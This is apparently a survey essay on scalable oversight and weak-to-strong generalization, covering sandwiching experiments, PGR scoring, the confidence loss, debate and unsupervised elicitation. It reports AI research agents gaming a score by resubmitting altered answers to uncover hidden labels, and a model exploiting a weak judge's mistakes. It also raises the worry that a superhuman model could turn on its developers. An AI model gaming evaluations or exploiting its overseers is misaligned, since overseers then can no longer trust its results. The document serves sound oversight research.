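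The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, comes from the Gemini result. The figure is flattering because Gemini scored 0.464 when it wrote the document from the initial request with no conversation, and the improvement over that score is about 19%. For Claude, the same comparison shows a rise from 0.597 to 0.618, or less than 4%.

Language models filled most of the human roles in this sandwiching experiment. One model played the user, and another did the expert's job with a checklist. The simulated user gave the agreed human answer about 68% of the time, compared with 72% agreement between human annotators, so it imitated people fairly well on individual questions. One human non-expert also tried the system on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

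Zhou and colleagues also dropped the static-model relaxation. They trained the interviewer, the model that asks the questions, penalizing it for how often the simulated user replied that they didn't care. The average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the expert evaluation raised it to 0.559, but this breaks Cotra's rule that experts stay out of training. In both cases they trained only the interviewer, not the stronger model that wrote the document, so the experiment still doesn't show non-experts aligning the sandwiched model itself.

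Their account of the problem is wider than Anthropic's because it includes the time and effort users need to explain what they want and check what they get, as well as users' limited expertise. Their approach also moves much of the oversight to before the work begins, whereas a critic or a debate helps people judge work that already exists.

### Oversight or general capability?

Sandwiching relies on test questions, and in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) questioned what such tests measure. The title means presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 standard benchmarks that best separated the models. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their ranking by capability score, with 100% meaning an identical order.

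For scalable oversight, Ren and colleagues examined QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose creators intended it for oversight experiments. Scores on QuALITY correlated 88.8% with general capability, and scores on GPQA 77.7%. The capability benchmarks correlated only 67.5% with one another on average. MMLU, the other test in Anthropic's experiment, was one of the 12 benchmarks used to define general capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods built on such datasets are repackaged ways of making models more capable.

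The correlations show that we can infer almost nothing about a model's safety from its score on QuALITY. But an oversight experiment using QuALITY may still measure more than capability. A sandwiching experiment holds the model fixed and compares people's accuracy with and without a method, so differences between models don't affect the result. Ren and colleagues reason similarly about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are. They find that it mostly tracks accuracy when researchers compare different models, but they allow that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

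Their criticism applies more strongly to Bowman and colleagues' definition of alignment. In the 2022 paper, a model is misaligned on a task if it could do well after modest training or better prompting but does poorly when asked directly. By that definition, any trick that gets more correct answers from a model improves its alignment. Prompting the chatbot to reason step by step and picking the best of 20 attempts raised its MMLU score from 61.9% to 65.6%, which most people would call a gain in capability.

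Ren and colleagues also give arguments for and against the field as a whole, though they consider such arguments unreliable without measurement. The argument for it is that people will need some way to give feedback to systems that surpass them, for instance to stop those systems from writing subtly malicious code. The arguments against it are that developers will need better-than-human feedback anyway to keep making models more capable, and that other tools, such as lie detectors and vulnerability scanners, might catch many of the same failures. The first objection shows that companies have commercial reasons to do the work, not that the work is useless for safety.

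### When no expert can check the answer

Sandwiching requires someone who can judge the result, but the 2022 definition concerns systems for which there may be no such person. In an appendix to the 2021 post, Cotra admitted being very unsure how researchers would proceed once models outperformed everyone. Cotra's starting assumption was that methods that had worked across several sandwiched tasks would have a good chance of still working, provided no expert knowledge had leaked into them. The 2025 results are a reason for caution, because they show that a method can succeed because of what the non-experts already know. Cotra also conceded that the proposed projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well during training and turns harmful later.

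In intermediate cases, no single expert can answer a question, but several experts each know part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", with which an expert marks a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

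Such labels can be enough to estimate accuracy. Suppose each question has four options, and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI system is wrong, it has a one in three chance of picking the ruled-out option. If it picks that option on 5% of questions, it is wrong on about 15% of them, even though nobody knows which other answers are mistaken. The paper derives such an estimator and combines plentiful complementary labels with a few ordinary ones. This extends sandwiching to questions where the relevant knowledge is divided among people, but it still requires experts who can each rule out a wrong option.

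## OpenAI's 2023 paper: weak supervisors and strong models

Sandwiching experiments depend on people who have time to question a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced those people with a small language model. They trained a much larger model on the small one's answers, many of them wrong, to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better than its supervisor. Their team called the problem of aligning superhuman models "superalignment".

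### Superalignment and the "weak-to-strong" terms

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team that July. The company promised it 20% of the computing power secured so far and gave it four years to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The December paper uses "superalignment" for that challenge and adds three terms of its own:

- The weak-to-strong learning problem is the situation in which a weak supervisor oversees a much more capable model. People supervising a superhuman model would be one case. A small model supervising a large one is another, and researchers can study it now.
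- Weak-to-strong generalization is an experimental result, in which a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor.
- Weak-to-strong techniques are training methods meant to produce more of that result.

Burns and colleagues don't always distinguish the result from the methods. An appendix gives "the goal of weak-to-strong generalization" as aligning the first model that can automate alignment research. The term must refer to a method there, since a result can't have a goal. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is clearer, saying that the techniques are meant to "finetune a strong pretrained model to generalize well from weak supervision".

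"Weak supervision" is an older and broader term in machine learning for unreliable labels from any source. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses it for scarce data, noisy rewards and stand-in rewards that need no correct answers, none of which involves a weaker model.

### Better judgments, or better use of bad ones

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, defined scalable oversight in an interview with Filan (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*) as a portfolio of techniques that "leverage AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks". His examples included debate and recursive reward modelling. Most of the methods in the 2016 paper would not fit this definition.

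OpenAI's July plan listed generalization separately from scalable oversight, as the study of how models extend human oversight to tasks that people can't supervise. Burns and colleagues kept that division. They wrote that scalable oversight techniques improve people's ability to supervise and usually need problems with a helpful structure, such as problems that can be split into parts. Their own work tried to get models to perform well where people can't supervise reliably. They considered the two approaches complementary. Other researchers separate them differently.

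They also said that their experimental setup could compare both kinds of method. In the code review example, one team might give the weak supervisor a critic to help it label more changes correctly. Another team might leave the labels alone and alter how the strong model learns from them. Both teams could then measure how often the trained strong model tells safe changes from unsafe ones.

### Three training runs and one score

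Each experiment on the language tasks had three training runs:

1. Researchers train a small model on half of the examples, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and it labels the other half, making some mistakes.
2. They train a large model on the small model's labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

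The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the strong student 75% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, 1 if it reached 80%, and −0.25 if it fell to 55%.

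In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one answer in five wrong. The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose a critic raises the weak supervisor's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and the student again reaches 75%. The same student accuracy gives a PGR of 0.75 measured from the unaided supervisor but 0.5 measured from the aided one. A fair comparison between critics and training methods would have to measure both from the unaided supervisor.

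### What the 2023 experiments found

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from that family, not GPT-2 itself. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested the models on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels as they were | What helped |
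|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences |

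In the paper's summary of the language results, GPT-4 trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The loss had a larger effect in the hardest case, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

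The preference task matters most for oversight because reward models perform it in RLHF. Extra training on the conversations raised PGR on this task by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 only when the researchers also stopped training at the point of highest accuracy, measured against the correct answers. They called this cheating because a real supervisor wouldn't have those answers. They concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

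The chess results show that PGR can be positive even when training makes the student worse. Some large students with very weak supervisors chose worse moves than the same models did with no puzzle training. PGR doesn't reflect this because it compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with the same model before training. An audience member raised the same worry at a talk Burns gave that week, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Burns replied that prompting the untrained model was competitive for the very largest models but did much worse for smaller ones.

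### The confidence loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and here it measures how far the student's answer is from a target. In ordinary training the target is the weak supervisor's label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the weak supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that an answer is correct and the student gives 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. The largest students used an α of 0.75, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student's estimate changes much less. α rose from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominated at the start.

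The method works when the student's confident disagreements are usually right. If the supervisor were right about this answer, the target would still be 0.83, and training would reinforce the student's mistake. The rounding rule also assumed that half the answers in each batch were "yes", which suited the researchers' balanced datasets. Code changes would need a different assumption, since perhaps one in a thousand is dangerous. Burns and colleagues say this balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it does not extend to open-ended writing.

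The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the advantage was too uneven to be statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the 2023 finding that the loss had little benefit at these model sizes. EleutherAI used a different measure of accuracy, so its PGR figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

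### When the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

Training rewards the student for giving its supervisor's answers, so it is odd that the student does better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, the student would learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes too, and PGR would fall to zero. The student does better partly because it has trouble learning those mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did.

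The strong model also has knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates whether differences in knowledge explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%.

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of mistake matters. In one experiment, the weak supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes perfectly, and it improved very little on the supervisor. The researchers then replaced those mistakes with random ones at the same rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

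In the most extreme version, the researchers added the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels just by repeating the verdict. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

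Human mistakes may be closer to the predictable kind. A strong model would learn little from scattered slips of attention, but it could copy a consistent error, such as the code reviewer's tendency to trust confident descriptions.

### From small models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors. One is what they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, errors included, because they learn from human writing. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting what small models would say. Copying the supervisor may therefore be much easier for a superhuman model than it was for GPT-4.

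The other is pretraining leakage. The strong models were trained on huge amounts of human text, which very probably included questions like those in the tests. The weak labels may only have prompted the models to use answers people had given in that text. A superhuman ability would not appear in human writing in the same way, and could be harder to draw out.

An experiment with image models avoided this second problem. The strong models had learned from unlabeled pictures, and their supervisor, an older model called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. One student reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was about 0.42. A student can therefore generalize beyond its supervisor on a task it has never seen anyone do. But the experiment doesn't address imitation, because nobody had trained the image models to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

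OpenAI's wider plan rested on further assumptions. One was that a model that had only been pretrained would be highly intelligent but would have no long-term goals that gave it reason to deceive its trainers. Another, given as an example, was that the student would have no more than about 10,000 times the supervisor's effective computing power. Burns and colleagues say these assumptions may not hold and that researchers need to test them.

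It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the training had worked, because calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have. When a listener asked about this at the talk, Burns suggested checking whether the labels fit only one way of generalizing or several that disagree, and distrusting the result if there were several. He said most of that work was still to be done. EleutherAI concluded that somebody would have to verify the student's behaviour against a signal more reliable than ordinary human judgment. It therefore called weak-to-strong generalization "not itself a complete solution to scalable oversight", relating the two more closely than OpenAI did.

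### Weak-to-strong research in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have changed who supervises and what the supervisor provides. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and lets the strong model learn how much weight to give each. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one was best.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes critiques of the strong model's work instead of labelling it. The hypothesis is that weak supervisors "may not need to solve or judge the full task" to be useful. The paper presents the method as a contribution to both scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, so OpenAI's 2023 division between the two is hard to apply here.

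The highest scores come from an April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on the problem. The agents, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The two models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task much like the one that had produced poor results in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

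The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since they had 800 hours of combined working time and could invent methods. Many of their ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the labels the weak model was most confident in, and then more gently on all of them. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated where the weak model was likely to be wrong and relied more on the strong model's own predictions there.

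A more serious problem is that the agents, though they never saw the correct labels directly, could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a way of choosing between methods. The student's training labels came from a weak supervisor, but the search for a training method relied at every step on the ground truth, which a human supervising a superhuman model would not have.

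Some agents exploited the score more directly. They changed one answer, resubmitted, and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests and read off the result, using neither the weak supervisor nor the strong model's knowledge. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries, but the results show that a high PGR can come from something other than weak-to-strong learning.

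Tests on other data are better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, gives a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the agents' best method, after some retuning of its settings. The coding figure was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one of the ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's preferences properly. In its summary, Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so they may not have tested the best method on the larger model. So far, the near-perfect score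 comes from only one pair of small models on one kind of task.

Wen and colleagues call the problem "weak-to-strong supervision" and include methods "with or without leveraging generalization". That is close to what the 2023 paper called the weak-to-strong learning problem, and Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both papers. In its summary, Anthropic uses "scalable oversight" for the research area concerned with aligning models smarter than people, and calls weak-to-strong supervision a proxy for it. In this usage scalable oversight covers roughly what OpenAI meant by superalignment, whereas Leike had defined it in 2023 as AI help for human evaluators.

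In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied AI agents to ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. They name scalable oversight as an example of a task that is, by contrast, hard to supervise. They write that automating such research is riskier because flawed human judgment can let an AI researcher's errors through.

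## Whether the term covers methods that rely on generalization

In December 2023, the month OpenAI published its weak-to-strong experiments, two blog posts examined how the new methods related to scalable oversight, and both treated them as separate from it. Many later papers count weak-to-strong methods as a kind of scalable oversight, and at least one counts scalable oversight as a kind of weak-to-strong method. The disagreement is over whether a method counts as oversight if the overseer's judgment does not improve. There is little dispute about what the methods do.

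### Strengthen the teacher or help the student

Machine learning usually relies on labels from people who are better at the task than the model being trained. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) describes two responses for when this stops being true. It defines scalable oversight as making the overseer more capable than the system again, and keeping it so as the system improves. The system itself often helps, as when one copy of a model argues against another. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the overseer weaker than the system and tries to make the system learn the right thing from imperfect labels.

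They call these "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem" and want researchers to treat them as one research direction, comparing each new technique with techniques of the other kind and with mixtures of the two.

They thought the two had stayed apart partly for practical reasons. Debate and critique need a weak model that can follow instructions, and few models could do so well enough in 2023. Generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap between the models is large, but a GPT-2-level supervisor can't make use of a debate. This has since become less of an obstacle. In 2026, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* used a model with 1.7 billion parameters as a critic for one with 8 billion.

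### Weak labels under six definitions

Suppose the code reviewer labels 1,000 changes as safe or unsafe and gets a quarter of them wrong. Developers train a stronger model on these labels, hoping it will do better than the reviewer. Whether this is scalable oversight depends on the definition. In addition to the definitions from 2016, 2022 and 2023, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of designing oversight mechanisms that scale with the intelligence of the systems they oversee.

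| Definition | Does this training fit? |
|---|---|
| 2016 paper: learning well from too few evaluations | Yes, if noisy feedback counts as limited feedback; the main examples assumed correct evaluations |
| 2022 paper, abstract: supervising systems that may outperform people | Yes, as an attempt at the problem |
| 2022 paper, introduction: providing labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable | No, because a quarter of the labels are wrong |
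| 2022 paper, later passage: any technique for reliably using or training a more capable model | Yes, if the trained model turns out to be reliable |
| Anthropic, 2025: oversight mechanisms that scale with the system | Anthropic says yes, although the labels don't improve as the student does |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023: making the overseer stronger than the system | Apparently not, because the reviewer is as weak as before |

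The broad definitions describe a problem, so they cover any method meant to solve it. If scalable oversight is a problem, it's a category mistake to contrast it with weak-to-strong generalization, which is a result that may or may not occur in an experiment. OpenAI's setup, in which a small model supervises a larger student, would simulate the problem, and researchers could use it to test debate as well as new training objectives. The term "weak-to-strong generalization" doesn't specify a method unless someone adds how people supply the labels and how the student learns from them.

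The narrow definition may not exclude much either. If it covers every method that works by improving the training labels, it arguably covers the confidence loss in OpenAI's experiments, which could turn a weak label of 0.3 into a target of about 0.83 when the student confidently disagreed. This changes the training objective, but we could equally say that the student corrects the label before learning from it. One of the methods that AI agents found in 2026 is even harder to exclude because, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it, the student trains on labels that the method has already revised.

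We can avoid this conclusion by requiring the overseer's judgment to improve, not just the labels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write of both a stronger "supervision signal" and a stronger overseer, but the first mixed method they propose fits only one of these descriptions.

### A reward model trained on confident ratings

The method starts with AI-assisted ratings and keeps only some of them. Here it is with invented numbers:

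1. A reviewer compares 1,000 pairs of code changes. Working alone, the reviewer would pick the better change in 650 of them.
2. For each pair, the reviewer first asks the model to criticize both changes. With this help, the reviewer picks correctly in 750 pairs.
3. The reviewer also records how confident each choice was. They are confident about 400 pairs and right about 360 of those, or 90%. They are unsure about the other 600 and right about 390, or 65%.
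4. Developers discard the 600 unsure ratings and train a reward model on the 400 confident ones.
5. The reward model then scores new changes of every kind, including the kind that left the reviewer unsure.

The second step is scalable oversight under any definition, because the critiques improve the reviewer's judgments. The fourth step strengthens the supervision signal by raising the accuracy of the training labels from 75% to 90%, but it doesn't change the reviewer's judgments or make the reviewer better at the hard pairs. Success now depends on how the reward model handles those pairs. If it matches the reviewer's 90% on the easy pairs and gets 80% of the hard pairs right, its overall accuracy is 84%, above the assisted reviewer's 75%. If it gets only 60% of the hard pairs right, its overall accuracy is 72%, below the reviewer's.

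In a variant, developers keep all 1,000 ratings and add a training objective that encourages confident predictions from the reward model. The part that relies on generalization is then the training algorithm rather than the choice of data, but the purpose is the same. Both versions also depend on the reviewer's confidence being a good guide to accuracy. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, research made people more confident in a model's answer even when it was wrong.

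Radhakrishnan and colleagues' second mixed method starts with task decomposition, in which a person splits up a task and copies of a weaker model complete the parts. A stronger model then learns to imitate the combined result. Developers add random noise to the labels, hoping that the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of the person and the weaker models.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a method of this type. Two models argue for several rounds over whether an answer to a science question is correct. A weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and a strong student model trains on the labels. The title presents debate as a way to improve weak-to-strong generalization, but the same procedure could be called scalable oversight followed by ordinary training.

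In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the weak model only comments, and the strong model then revises its answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them raised the strong model's first-attempt accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On an instruction-following test, a different pair of models improved from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of the gain may come from giving the strong model a second try, which it didn't get without the critic.

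The paper then trains the strong model to answer as it would have after a useful critique. But it keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer matches the ground truth, so the weak model does not have to judge the full task.

### Leike's combinations and the "leap of faith"

The second post from December 2023, Jan Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, says that either approach could align superhuman models alone if it worked perfectly. Leike expected developers to use both in practice, and listed eight combinations:

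- Three use weak-to-strong training to build a reward model or a judge. The training data are AI-assisted ratings, human verdicts on debates, or ratings of tasks too small to split further.
- Two apply the approaches one after the other, in either order.
- One divides up the tasks. Assisted people supervise what they can, and developers rely on generalization where judging an answer is no easier than producing it, where data are scarce, or where conditions change after training.
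- Two use one approach to check a model trained with the other.

In several of these combinations, it is hard to say what the weak-to-strong part is. Developers who train a reward model on AI-assisted ratings in the ordinary way already hope that it generalizes, so a combination adds something to recursive reward modelling only if it also specifies a better training technique.

Leike worried mainly that relying on generalization for tasks nobody can check means taking a "leap of faith", and was "not a fan" of doing so. Evidence from other tasks would help, and very expensive evaluations might settle a few cases. But Leike expected a superhuman model to understand when its developers were taking the leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. Weak-to-strong training could still be useful for validation, or for reducing the number of assisted judgments needed.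 This second use is close to the problem that the 2016 paper called scalable oversight.

The post also estimates how far the methods need to reach. Leike aimed to align models with up to about four orders of magnitude more effective pretraining compute than human-level models, or 10,000 times as much. The estimate divides the distance roughly like this:

| Source | Orders of magnitude covered |
|---|---|
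| Simple weak-to-strong generalization | 1 |
| Judging work being easier than doing it | 1 to 2 |
| Scalable oversight and other techniques | 1 to 2 |

If judging contributes only one order of magnitude, the last row has to contribute two. Leike based the middle row partly on OpenAI's work on following instructions, where what workers could judge was about two to three orders of magnitude beyond what they could demonstrate. The table lists that advantage in a separate row, although debate and critique also depend on it.

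Leike called the target of four orders of magnitude a rough educated guess. The goal was an AI system that could do alignment research better than people and then work on superintelligence, which Leike put at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level. The estimate assumes that gains from different methods add up, but none of the experiments on mixed methods has tested this over such a range.

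### Where later papers draw the line

In 2025 and 2026, several papers treated weak-to-strong generalization as part of scalable oversight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists it with debate and iterated amplification as scalable oversight proposals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses the same three under the heading "Scalable Oversight". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes weak-to-strong supervision as one way for oversight to produce a training signal. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* lists weak-to-strong generalization as a line of research on scalable oversight.

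Anthropic's 2025 recommendations give the clearest account of why the term might cover both methods that improve the oversight signal and methods that rely on generalization. As tasks get harder, the signal can be noisy, contain systematic errors, or cost too much to obtain in sufficient quantity. The third is the problem the term described in 2016. One approach is to use AI assistance to repeatedly turn an imperfect reward signal R into a better one, R′. The recommendations describe using R as it is and hoping for good generalization as "another approach to scalable oversight".

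Anthropic considers systematic errors the hardest case. Its example is a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give the answers the teacher will mark correct, even when the student knows they are wrong. Generalization is more promising when errors are random, because there is no pattern for the student to exploit.

Other texts treat weak-to-strong generalization as separate from scalable oversight. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, describe the former as the problem of improving a strong model with a weak supervisor, and the latter as the problem of supplying reliable supervision. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* likewise calls weak-to-strong generalization a "complementary direction". Recchia and colleagues' position is less clear, since they mention weak-to-strong generalization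 in a discussion of "this and related problems".

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) says scalable oversight can instead be seen as an approach to weak-to-strong generalization, the one in which the weak model supplies rewards to the strong one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* similarly lists the paper "Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight" under weak-to-strong generalization. This makes sense if "weak-to-strong generalization" means the whole situation of a weak overseer and a strong system, which OpenAI had called the weak-to-strong learning problem.

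Most of these classifications come from short surveys of related work, and few of the texts argue for them. The classifications show that usage is inconsistent, but there are too few of them to establish which usage is more common.

### Good labels on other tasks, or no labels at all

Some generalization-based methods don't use weak labels. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on tasks easy enough for people to label accurately, in the hope that it will also do well on harder ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prefer to train on equally hard tasks that people happen to know how to check. Their example is designing secure cryptography, which may be no easier than AI safety research but has been studied far more. Developers would supervise a system well on cryptography and hope that its good behaviour carries over to safety research. The overseer gains no ability to judge safety research,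 so this approach fits the narrow definition no better than training on weak labels does.

Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model that has only been pretrained label its own training data. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

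score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can guess each label from all the others. (Formally, it is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing the rest.) The number α sets how much this counts against contradictions. In the paper's example, the model has to label four statements as true or false:

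- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two statements contradict each other, as do the last two, so one statement in each pair must be true and the other false. The highest-scoring choice labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, because both labels fit the same idea of harmlessness that the model learned in pretraining. For larger datasets, the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs contradictions as it goes and keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that don't, but less often as the search goes on.

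Training on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy at checking solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. It gave 68.0% accuracy at judging which of two chatbot answers was better, compared with 65.5% for human labels. The researchers also chose a task that models do much better than people, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. People got 60% right, while the model got about 80% whether it was trained on these labels or on correct ones.

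They then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. However, the method can only draw out ideas the model already has. When the researchers defined the better poem as whichever one mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

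Wen, Ankner and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation "a special case of weak-to-strong generalization" that ignores the weak human supervision. This stretches the 2023 definition, which compares a student with the supervisor who labelled its data. The paper mentions scalable oversight separately, as a way for people to check that the model has understood their instructions as intended. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a group with some of the same authors, later used unsupervised elicitation as one of four baselines for weak-to-strong supervision. Another baseline trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak one, so the category now also included a method that strengthens supervision.

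*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) doesn't follow the usual division between scalable oversight and methods that rely on generalization. It groups debate with Internal Coherence Maximization because both can make a language model more accurate without external supervision. Leike made a similar suggestion in 2023, describing task decomposition, weak-to-strong training and cross-examination as different ways to check whether a model's claims are consistent. With enough checks, a model would have to either tell the truth or lie extremely consistently.

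A model can be consistent about the wrong thing, though. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on data designed to be less convenient than the usual benchmarks. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When a prompt included a character agreeing with one of two mathematics solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.

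Another test, which resembles the code review problem, required the methods to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. The score was the chance of ranking a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. None of the unsupervised methods exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard method reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

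Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, rather than the algorithm itself, and they left out weak-to-strong methods. They note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they tested. They worry more broadly that people would use unsupervised elicitation where they have no correct answers, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

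### What each boundary is good for

The narrow boundary makes it easier to see what a method needs in order to work. Experimenters can test whether a method improves the reviewer's judgments before they train anything, by comparing those judgments with ground truth. Better judgments are also useful after training, when someone has to decide whether to accept a model's answer, the situation *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies. A better way of learning from weak labels doesn't help that person directly, though they could consult a reward model trained this way.

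Poor judgments can also do more damage as training continues. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy peaked and then fell. When a second copy of the stronger model criticized each solution first, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed high for much longer. This form of debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments.

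The results also show that the weak judge produced more than half of the possible improvement without help, although stopping at peak accuracy would have required correct answers to identify the peak. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on correct answers. Measured from 66.7%, as in OpenAI's 2023 formula, PGR is about 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 for debate. Kenton and colleagues measure the gap from 72.6% instead, and report that debate recovered 45% of it.

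This supports the broad boundary, which lets researchers compare every method by the behaviour of the system it produces. The broad boundary also reflects that every method used in training relies on generalization to some extent, so even an overseer who never made a mistake would not guarantee good behaviour on new cases. In the same experiments, even the model trained on correct answers did less well on new problems than on the ones it had practised, and the gap was wider than for the models trained with a judge.

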